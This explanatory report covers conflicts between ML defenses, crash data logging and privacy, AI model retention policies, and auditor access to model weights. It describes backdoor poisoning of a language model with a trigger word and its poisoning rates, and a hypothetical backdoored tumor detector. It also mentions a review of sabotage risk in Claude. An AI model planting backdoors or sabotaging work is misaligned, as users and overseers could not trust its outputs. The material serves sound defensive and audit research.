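For a tumor detector, the rare group might be patients with an unusual cancer. Overall accuracy could hide the problem, because if 8s made up 0.9% of the images in use, as they did in training, a 20-point drop on them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. A hospital that trains privately should therefore test each dangerous condition separately, although it may have few scans of the rarest ones.

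Part of this conflict follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. Suppose that, without a particular scan, training has a 10% chance of producing a detector that recognizes a rare tumor. At an ε of 1, adding that scan can raise the chance to at most 27%. With two such scans the limit is 74%, and with three there is effectively no limit. More examples from different patients would therefore help. Repeating the same scans during training, a common remedy for rare cases, cannot simply be added to DP-SGD, because it gives those records more influence than the privacy calculation assumes.

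*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes several attempts to even out the accuracy loss between groups by varying the gradient clipping, including the method in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020). It also cites theoretical results that a highly accurate yes-or-no classifier cannot be both private and fair between groups.

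### Ownership checks

In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 models to classify MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tested whether three ownership checks still work when models undergo private or adversarial training. The checks were watermarks, radioactive data and dataset inference. Radioactive data consists of training images with tiny alterations that leave a measurable trace in any model trained on them. Dataset inference examines how far the owner's training records lie from a suspected copy's decision boundaries.

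| Ownership check | With private training (ε = 3) | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Conflict: the model gives 12% to 36% of the watermark labels, down from 97% to 99% | Conflict on two datasets: the watermark survives, but accuracy on altered images falls from 69% to 51% (clothing) and from 82% to 65% (photographs) |
| Radioactive data | No conflict: the trace is weaker but detectable | Conflict: the trace almost disappears |
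| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

Private training weakens watermarks because the model has to memorize the odd images used as the watermark, and DP-SGD limits what it can learn from any one image. Radioactive images withstand private training better because many of them push the model in the same direction. But the alterations to these images resemble adversarial examples, so adversarial training trains the model not to respond to them.

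Whether two protections conflict depends on the thresholds used to judge them. Szyller and Asokan counted a watermark as failing if its accuracy dropped by more than 30 percentage points, which is strict for an owner who only needs evidence of copying. With ten possible answers, a model that was not copied would match about 10 of 100 random labels, and 30 or more only about once in 40 million tries. The weakened watermarks on digits (36%) and clothing (30%) would therefore still be strong evidence against someone who stole the model file. The one on photographs (12%) would be worthless as evidence, since a model that was not copied would do as well about 30% of the time. However, private training had already reduced accuracy on photographs from 92% to 38%, so few people would want to steal that model.

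Relaxing the settings did not produce a good compromise. Raising ε improved the watermark, but the model still gave fewer than half of the watermark's labels. Permitting only smaller alterations in adversarial training removed the conflict for images of clothing but not for photographs, and it left the model less protected against larger alterations. Making up to 35% of the training images radioactive lowered accuracy without restoring the trace.

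For DP-SGD and watermarking, it worked better to apply DP-SGD only to the main training data and train the model on the watermark images separately, by ordinary training. When the researchers did this, the model gave 97% of the watermark labels for digits, 99% for clothing and 67% for photographs. Szyller and Asokan ask whether such a model still counts as private. The patients' guarantee should hold if the owner chose the watermark images without using patient data, because learning those images reveals nothing more about the patients. The same separation did not resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

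Dataset inference avoided every conflict, but it has a serious flaw in that it can wrongly identify an independently trained model as a copy. When researchers split CIFAR-10 in half and trained a model on each part, the check identified one model as a copy of the other with high confidence. A hospital that honestly trained its own model on similar scans could also be falsely accused of copying.

Different companies may also add these protections without telling each other. Suppose a data seller supplies "radioactive" images, which are marked so that the seller can detect when a model was trained on them. If a carmaker then uses adversarial training, the seller loses its proof that the carmaker used the images. The carmaker may never notice the conflict.

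### Overfitting and memorization as a common cause

In *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie such interactions. They measure overfitting as the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. They measure memorization of a single record as the probability that the model predicts it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it.

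Private training suppresses the memorization that watermarks need. It also makes a model perform worse on rare cases that it can learn only by memorizing them. Adversarial training makes a model depend more on its training records, so it is easier to detect whether a particular record was in the training data.

The framework predicts new effects using a list of factors connected with overfitting and memorization, such as the model's size and how differently it treats training records and other records. If a factor makes an attack easier, a defense that increases it should raise the risk of that attack, and a defense that reduces it should lower the risk.

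The researchers tested two predictions on census data:

- **Fairness training should make it harder to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output.** With ten features per person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 features, fairness training made almost no difference.
- **Explanations should reveal the make-up of the training data.** An attacker used explanations to tell whether 50% or 10% of the people in the training data were women. With one explanation method, the attacker was right 81% of the time when the model used 15 features but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when it used 35.

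Both results support the framework, but they are limited evidence because they come from only two tests, chosen partly for the convenience of their code. The explanation test also used guessing as its baseline, so it does not measure marginal leakage.

The factors can also point in opposite directions. In the framework's tables, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them point toward less leakage, although Song and colleagues measured more. The framework gets the right answer by giving the most weight to how differently the model behaves on training records and other records. The researchers explain that inference attacks exploit this difference directly, but they acknowledge that choosing the dominant factor takes expert judgment. The framework is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them.

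### Predicting whether two defenses will work together

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan address the narrower question of whether a second defense makes the first ineffective. Under a simple existing rule, two defenses are compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). Their method, Def\Con, is instead based on how each defense works.

1. If both defenses act at the same stage, they conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the training data, because it can overwrite the earlier one.
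2. If they act at different stages, they conflict when the earlier defense relies on a weakness that the later one removes.

A watermark in the training data relies on the model learning a backdoor, a hidden link between an unusual input and a chosen answer. Removing backdoors after training would therefore remove the watermark too.

Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations from earlier studies, compared with 40% for the simple rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of a method's accuracy on conflicting combinations and its accuracy on compatible ones. Def\Con's 86% on 30 new combinations, compared with 36% for the simple rule, is better evidence because the researchers had used earlier studies to design the method. But Def\Con does not account for the model's ordinary accuracy, so it could approve a pair of defenses that both keep working in a tumor detector that is too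 inaccurate to use.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these tests used small image classifiers or models of tabular data. The largest network in the explanation test had about 733,000 parameters, whereas current language models have billions. Some of the conflicts may be weaker or take a different form in large models.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for consistently measuring how a defense affects eight kinds of risk. In its tests on small models, adversarial training had no consistent effect on an attacker's ability to infer a person's race or sex, but it often made models easier to copy faithfully. However, the comparison gives no fidelity figure for copies of undefended models. On one set of face images, the copy's fidelity reached almost 100% as the original model's accuracy fell to 66%, so the original may simply have become easier to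 imitate as it got worse.

The library's most useful result for larger models is for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. The researchers trained small add-on layers to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a backdoor by adding the meaningless word "cf" to some of the 67,349 training sentences and giving every altered sentence the same label. The table shows how often the trigger word then produced that label.

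| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Private training, which is meant to protect the people in the data, also blocked small backdoors. It reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points at an ε of 8 and 7.6 points at an ε of 1. But it gave almost no protection against backdoors once 5% of the sentences contained the trigger, because differential privacy limits the influence of individual records much more than that of large groups.

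The result probably also applies to watermarks, since many are backdoors that the owner plants on purpose. An owner could make a watermark survive private training by using thousands of examples, but an attacker could do the same with a malicious backdoor. DP-SGD treats 67 poisoned sentences the same way as 67 legitimate examples of a rare case, so the protection against small attacks may also reduce accuracy on the rare cases that matter for safety. The experiment did not measure accuracy on rare groups, so it is unknown whether a model of this size loses as much accuracy on them as the digit classifier did.

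Membership leakage also occurs in large models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that strong attacks can succeed against them, although the attacker has to train several comparison models, which is often too expensive. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines how defenses for language models, including private training, affect other risks such as misuse and toxicity. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) studies conflicts among six defenses for safety, privacy and fairness. One is a form of adversarial training that alters the numbers representing words inside the model, because words themselves, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts.

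Amulet cannot yet apply two defenses during the same training run, so it cannot test adversarial and private training together. A hospital that wanted both would have to build and test the combination itself, and would need enough scans of each dangerous condition to measure any loss in the model's performance on it.

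## Safety logs and the duty to keep little personal data

Tests before release cannot cover every situation a learned component will encounter, so companies also record what it does in use. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist, the recording may show whether glare obscured the camera's view or the detector misclassified the cyclist as a shadow. It may also show where the passenger lives and the faces of people on the street. The legal principle of data minimization limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, which restricts how much of the recording the company may keep.

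### Event recorders and continuous logs

An event data recorder keeps a short record of the moments around a crash. While the car is moving, the recorder stores readings such as speed and braking in a temporary buffer and continuously overwrites the oldest ones. If an airbag goes off or the forces on the car cross a set threshold, the recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory. A continuous log keeps data from every trip without needing a trigger, even when nothing goes wrong.

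In December 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), extended the snapshot that event data recorders keep from 5 to 20 seconds before a crash and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) thus increases the number of readings of each measurement from 10 to 200. Five seconds is a short record, since a car at 60 mph travels only about 130 meters in that time. The regulator's research had found that five seconds covered less than 1% of "total intersection event time", while 20 seconds covers up to 95% of the stages of crossing an intersection, such as a rolling stop. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

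A later rule, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), delays the change. For large manufacturers, a quarter of new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The standard applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, and NHTSA feared that an earlier deadline would lead some manufacturers to switch the recorders off.

One commenter on the rule asked for stronger privacy protection because speed, braking and seat belt use reveal how someone drives. NHTSA replied that recorders don't need to store personally identifiable data and that they overwrite all data except crash data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data also belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and others can access it only under listed exceptions. The conflict is mild for this kind of recorder, since fifteen more seconds of data per crash reveal little about a driver's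 life and may explain the crash.

### What speed and braking leave out

A conventional recorder can show that a robotaxi was traveling at 40 mph and never braked before it hit a cyclist. Investigators also need records from the learned component to find out why the car did not brake.

| Record | Question it helps answer | Whom it may identify |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input, such as video | Was the cyclist visible? | Bystanders, other drivers and passengers |
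| Model version | Which other cars have the same fault? | Nobody by itself |
| Detected objects and confidence scores | Did the detector report a cyclist? | Few people, unless someone combines it with other data |
| Planned route and commands | Did the car respond properly to what it had detected? | The passenger |

The model version matters because a company may update its whole fleet overnight. With the version and the exact sensor input, investigators can rerun the model to see whether it repeats the mistake, and test whether a newer version avoids it. To do this, they need access to the model, which the manufacturer may want to keep secret.

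A list of detected objects protects privacy better than video because it contains no faces, and it takes up much less space, but it cannot show what the detector missed. If the list contains a parked van and no cyclist, only the sensor input can show whether there was no cyclist or the detector failed. Investigators therefore need the sensor input most, even though it exposes the most people.

Removing names from a car's safety logs does not make them anonymous. A route that starts at the same house every morning and ends at the same office identifies the passenger almost as well as a name would. The car also records people on the sidewalk, who did not order it or agree to its terms and may not know that it recorded them.

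### Whether EU law requires and forbids the same log

Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose for which it is processed, and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The EU's AI Act adds duties to record and retain logs.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 5 | Organizations that decide why and how to use personal data | Keep no more than necessary, for no longer than necessary |
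| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The AI Act's duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the Act, a hospital could therefore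 use an old tumor detector that keeps no log for years after new detectors have to keep one.

A provider that keeps a modest log for six months should be able to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, despite their apparent conflict. Both of the AI Act's retention duties apply "unless provided otherwise" in other law, in particular data protection law, as the texts from artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26* show. The GDPR allows an organization to process personal data when this is necessary to meet a legal obligation.

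According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the system must record events relevant to finding risks, monitoring the product after sale and supervising its operation, but the article does not specify how much detail to record. The log could hold a few lines of text per scan or a copy of every scan. The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a provider must keep the required logs but cannot cite Article 12 as a reason to store everything. A vendor's guide from Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what the three purposes need and using pseudonyms where possible. This reading is sensible but has no legal force.

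The Act also leaves the storage period open. It must be at least six months and "appropriate to the intended purpose". If a detector misses a small tumor and doctors find it two years later, a log kept for only six months would be gone. The hospital could keep logs for longer but record only the scan's reference number, the model version and the output, since the scan itself will usually still be in the patient's file. This would preserve what investigators need without creating a second collection of medical images.

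Two duties in Article 26 conflict more directly. Police who use a system to search recorded images for a suspect generally need authorization, which they may request up to 48 hours late. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. But the log of that search may contain the suspect's face, and police must generally keep logs for six months. The duty to delete should prevail, because the six-month rule applies only where EU law does not provide otherwise. The police could still keep the time of the search and the refusal, without the suspect's face, so that a supervisor could count unauthorized searches.

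Regulators can also order a company to keep more data. The EU's AI Office may require operators of the AI systems it supervises to retain all the data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance. A provider that deletes data quickly therefore needs a way to suspend deletion.

### Recorders for cars under UN rules

The AI Act's logging duties do not directly cover cars. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply to AI in products under Section B of Annex I. Section B includes cars, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into it. EU lawmakers can still write similar requirements into the rules for those products.

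The main text on event recorders is *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). EU law makes an amended version binding. According to the Council of the European Union, it covers what a recorder must store, when the recorder may overwrite data and when it must lock a record so that later events cannot erase it. Further EU rules aim to protect the data from manipulation while keeping it available through a standard interface.

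A working group has proposed changes that would suit learned components better. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes new data to be recorded about collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and about what the car's safety systems did. A later draft summarized by GlobalAutoRegs adds emergency braking as a trigger, so a recorder could keep data from a near miss. Under that draft, countries could not refuse approvals under the older rules before September 2031. Governments and manufacturers still disagreed about sampling rates in June 2026.

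Automated cars also need a record of whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to NHTSA, such a system stores timestamped flags that distinguish human from machine operation, while an event recorder stores a series of readings for reconstructing a crash. The flags reveal very little about anyone outside the car, but they cannot show why the software failed to stop the car.

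The rules for more capable automated cars are unfinished. The June meeting left the rules on event recorders for these cars to the UN group on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA says a planned global regulation may include requirements for a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which the United States would have to consider adopting if it voted for the regulation.

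### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how automatic deletion can leave a manufacturer in control of the evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot and looking for a dropped phone when his Model S drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to Electrek, within about three minutes of the crash the car had packed sensor video, messages from its internal network and event recorder data into one file, sent it to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, explain that the car only marked its copy for deletion after Tesla's server confirmed receipt. According to court testimony, this was standard practice. A privacy engineer might well approve of the practice because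 it removes video of a dying woman from a wreck that strangers will handle.

But when the victims' side asked for the file, Tesla said it did not have it. A police investigator had taken the car's computers to a Tesla service center about two months after the crash and heard that the data was corrupted. In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' expert warned that this could start a software update or another automatic process that might put the file at risk. The two sides instead agreed to let an outside hacker work from a copy of the memory, and he found the key data within minutes.

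Tesla then said that the file had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with a Tesla engineer's testimony that someone had probably deleted the central copy, unless another copy survived. Tesla normally finds such files by searching an index for the number of the car's Autopilot computer or the number of the trip (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). A search should have been simple if the index was intact. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

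The file showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and still planned a path through the place where the couple stood. A conventional recorder would not have captured this. At 62 mph, the car would cover 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both sides relied on the same images, so the data also mattered to the company's defense.

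In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and held it liable for $243 million. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant and prejudicial, as Fortune (2025) reported. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company.

Keeping fewer copies of data usually reduces the risk to privacy, but here the copy that the system was designed to keep belonged to Tesla, which had a stake in the outcome. The plaintiffs succeeded only because the car had not yet overwritten its own copy. According to the hacker, Tesla has since restricted access to crash data so tightly that he could not extract it today. This presumably makes it harder for thieves to read a wrecked car's video, but it also makes victims more dependent on the manufacturer.

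### What a triggered recorder misses

An invented robotaxi gives a sense of how much a trigger reduces a log. The car drives for 10 hours a day, or 36,000 seconds, and five events each cause it to keep a 20-second snapshot with video. It keeps

5 × 20 / 36,000 = 100 / 36,000,

or about 0.3% of its day.

Storing snapshots instead of a continuous log protects bystanders even from lawful requests. Suppose police investigating a burglary ask the company for video from 50 robotaxis that passed the shop. With a continuous log, the company could hand over all 50 recordings. With snapshots unrelated to the burglary, each pass has about a 0.3% chance of having been stored, so the chance that the company has at least one is about 13%. A promise to refuse such requests would be weaker protection, because a court can overrule it. The drawback is that the missing video might have helped catch the burglar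 or clear an innocent suspect.

The greater safety problem is that a learned component can fail without setting off a trigger. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian, who jumps clear. The car neither brakes nor hits anyone, so the recorder overwrites the video 20 seconds later. An emergency braking trigger would not help, because the car does not brake for a pedestrian it has not detected.

If a fleet had 1,000 such misses in a month, snapshots unrelated to them would catch about three by chance. The company would have clear records of hard braking and almost none of the cars' most dangerous mistake. Its engineers might conclude that the cars brake too often and make them less cautious.

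The AI Act's minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification have a similar gap. They require the log to include the input image when a search produces a match, but not when it doesn't. If police use such a system to look for a missing child and it fails to recognize her, a log that meets only the minimum will not contain the image needed to find out why.

Triggers that do not depend on the detector can record some of the events it misses. A car could save a snapshot when the radar detects an obstacle that the camera's model does not, or when a passenger presses a button. These triggers can also miss events, because the radar may fail to detect the same pedestrian as the camera's model, and a passenger who is reading will not press the button.

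Random sampling doesn't depend on any sign of trouble. If each car also saved one random 20-second clip per hour, it would keep another 200 seconds a day, or about 0.6% of its footage. Among 1,000 missed pedestrians, these clips should capture five or six more. A fleet of 1,000 cars would produce 300,000 clips in 30 days, or 1,667 hours of video, which would take one person about 42 weeks to watch. A larger, slower model could search them for people the car's detector had missed, although it might share the detector's weaknesses if both were trained on similar data. Random clips can reveal a recurring fault, but they are unlikely to include any particular accident. They also record people who were nowhere near an incident, which makes them harder to justify under data minimization than a crash snapshot.

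### Keeping data in the car and splitting the key

A car could keep the last 24 hours of video in its own memory, encrypted, and overwrite it unless someone reports an incident. A pedestrian who jumped out of the car's way could then complain the next morning, before the video was erased. A hacker who broke into the company's servers would not find the video there, and a thief would have to take it from one car at a time. However, a fire after a crash can destroy the only copy. The car could guard against this by sending the company an encrypted copy after a serious crash, and the video would stay private if the company could not decrypt it alone.

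The key to a recording can be split so that the car's owner and the company can recover it only together. In a simplified example, the key is the number 7315. The owner receives a random number, 4821, and the company receives the difference, 2494. Adding the two numbers gives the key. Neither party can learn anything about the key from its own number, because sums wrap around to 0 after 9999, which leaves every four-digit key possible.

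This version is flawed for accident investigation because either party can block access by losing its share or refusing to provide it, as a driver who caused a crash might. One way to avoid this is to make the key the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and give each party one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. If the owner, the manufacturer and an accident agency each hold a point, any two can open the recording without the third.

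Such a scheme might have helped the victims in Florida, but only if the police had kept an encrypted copy, because it cannot recover a recording that nobody kept. It also would not protect a passenger if the manufacturer and the agency agreed to open the file without good reason, so the law would still have to define when they may open it.

In comments on the US rule, a group from the engineering society IEEE proposed locking crash data with encrypted digital keys. It warned that someone could otherwise plug into a car's diagnostic port after a crash and copy or delete the record. The owner and people with a legal exception would still have access to the data. NHTSA, the regulator, declined to adopt the proposal because it was outside the scope of the rule, so the decision doesn't show whether NHTSA thinks it would work.

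Pseudonyms are cheaper than split keys but protect privacy less. A company can replace a passenger's name with a random number and store the list linking the two in a separate place. The passenger's route can still reveal who they are. Blurring faces in the video protects bystanders better, but if investigators rerun the detector on the blurred video, it may behave differently than it did on the road. A company can use blurred copies for routine work and keep the originals locked away for investigating serious incidents.

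### Conversations with AI models

Providers of language models face the same choice over the text that customers send them. Many businesses want zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. A law firm may need this to protect its clients. But providers can detect some misuse only by looking at several requests together. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask in separate requests how a program stores passwords, how to scan a network and how to hide a file, all of which are ordinary questions for a system administrator.

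When Anthropic launched its Mythos-class models in June 2026, it therefore began keeping business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The policy did not affect consumer plans, where Anthropic already kept conversations. On 19 August, OpenAI instead promised eligible customers ZDR for its most advanced models in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems assessed each interaction separately. It previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

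CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed its policy less than three months after the launch, after customers objected. Its new program, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring with the option to store the retained data in a cloud that the customer controls. The program was due to roll out in phases from fall 2026, and eligible customers can use ZDR for their internal applications in the meantime. Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well its system detects misuse.

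A provider might not need to keep the text of customers' requests to detect a planned attack. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are three times as likely as other customers to ask each of a series of questions. One such question raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to only 0.03%. Ten multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the probability to about 86%. The provider could detect this pattern by updating one probability for each customer after every request, and could delete all the questions.

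The calculation assumes that each question is independent evidence, which is rarely true. A security consultant who asks one of these questions will probably ask the rest, so the real probability would be much lower. A reviewer who had the text could see that the customer was testing their own network. If the provider has only the score, it must either suspend a customer who may be innocent or ignore a warning that may be right, and it cannot learn which mistakes its detector makes. As a compromise, the provider could keep the text once the score passes a threshold, as an event recorder does after a crash, but by then it no longer has the earlier questions that raised the score.

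Storing the conversations in the customer's cloud preserves them for review and suits a company that worries about its own employees or about hackers using its account. It works less well if the company itself is the attacker, because the company can delete the evidence. The provider could store a cryptographic hash of each conversation, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. This would expose tampering without revealing what the customer wrote, but it could not bring back a deleted conversation. The provider would therefore have to decide in advance whether a missing record is reason enough to cut off a customer.

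## What certifiers may see: transparency against secrecy of weights and training data

A vendor's logs and test results are more convincing if somebody outside the company can check them. An audit is a structured evaluation of how well a system meets certain standards, and certification is an independent body's formal confirmation that it meets them. An auditor who can inspect the inside of a tumor detector is more likely to find a dangerous fault. But the auditor then needs access to the weights, which a thief would most like to steal, and perhaps to the patient scans in the training data.

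### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table's examples concern a tumor detector.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Compares the detector's answers with biopsy results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the activity of certain neurons | Checks whether two kinds of scan look alike to the detector |
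| De facto white-box | Any test on the model, but no way to copy the weights | Sends the vendor a program that searches for weaknesses |
| White-box | The weights, the gradients and the ability to retrain the model | Runs and retrains the detector without restrictions |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and the vendor's own test results | Learns that every training scan came from two clinics |

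### The argument for deep access

If an auditor with black-box access tests 3,000 randomly chosen scans and finds no errors, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the detector errs on fewer than one such scan in 1,000. A detector with that error rate would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000). The result gives no evidence about a backdoor that makes the detector label a scan "healthy" whenever a small white square appears in a corner, since ordinary scans don't contain the square. According to Casper and colleagues, black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss.

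With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for adversarial examples, and can retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability comes back. The second test matters for language models because several studies found that retraining on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo their safety training.

Black-box access has other limits. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Some faults are easier to find in the data than in the model. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found child abuse material in widely used training datasets.

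A good enough understanding of a model's internals could also give evidence that a fault is absent, which no finite number of queries can do without further assumptions. For example, an auditor may worry that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Asking it many questions can reveal cases where it does. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers this way. These tests are imperfect, and a classifier might miss information that the model uses.

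The paper surveys techniques instead of running the same audit at two levels of access, so it does not measure how many more faults deep access would find. Auditors can also get around some of the limits on their access. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, such access shows how the system would behave in practice, works for any kind of model, and avoids some risks of deeper access. Some risk remains, since an auditor can copy a simple model through queries alone.

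### The argument for secrecy

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND examined how to prevent such theft. Irregular, a company whose chief executive helped write the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and defines five levels of security, for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

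A later RAND report extends the framework to secret methods, such as a better way to train a model, and identifies 44 kinds of attack. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and documents, so an auditor with outside-the-box access may learn secrets without seeing the weights.

OpenAI told VentureBeat, for the article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through a programming interface so that it can keep control of the weights and source code.

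How much an audit adds to the risk of theft depends mainly on where it takes place. If 200 employees have access to the weights and each has a 0.01% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1.98%. Adding five auditors who work on the developer's premises under the same conditions raises it only to 2.03%. But if the auditors take a copy to an office where a leak is as likely as at the developer, the chance roughly doubles, to 3.9%. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk to secret methods than auditors do, because competitors regularly try to hire employees.

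Training data raises a different problem because the developer may have no right to share it. Patients may have agreed to let a hospital use their scans for research but not to let a testing company see them, and a publisher's license may forbid passing on its articles. A table from the developer is enough if an auditor only needs to know how many scans came from women over 70, but an auditor who suspects that the labels are wrong needs to see the scans.

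### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives inspectors access in stages. These inspectors include notified bodies, which are organizations, often private testing companies, that a member state has authorized to certify products. They also include market surveillance authorities, which are public bodies that check products on the market.

| Provision | Who gets access | To what | Main conditions |
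|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VII, point 4.3 | Notified body | Training, validation and test data | The access is relevant and limited to what the task requires |
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Notified body | The trained model, including relevant parameters | All other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the body gives reasons |
| Article 74(12) | Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the same kinds of data | The access is relevant and limited to what the task requires |
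| Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authority | Source code | The code is necessary to judge compliance, and checks based on data and documentation are exhausted or insufficient |
| Article 92 | European Commission | General-purpose models, including source code | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |

Article 78 requires inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary, store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. As with short-lived logs, deletion protects the data but makes it harder to recheck a decision years later.

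The staged approach keeps secrets from inspectors who do not need them, but it works only if simpler tests show when deeper ones are necessary. The detector with the hidden backdoor would pass every test on ordinary scans, so a notified body would have little reason to ask for the weights. The body could argue that black-box tests can never rule out backdoors, so they are always insufficient. But if regulators accepted that argument, the condition would no longer restrict access to the weights.

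For most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems without a notified body, so an outsider sees the model only if an authority later investigates. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and fine a provider that refuses access. Article 92 allows access through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means". It mentions source code but not weights, so a provider might dispute a request for its weights.

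Companies have tried to influence how deep such access goes. While EU lawmakers were working on the Act in 2021, Google told them that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the United States, the deepest audits have so far depended on agreements between companies and evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March, it read an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, along with other materials, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the parts that Anthropic removed from the public version.

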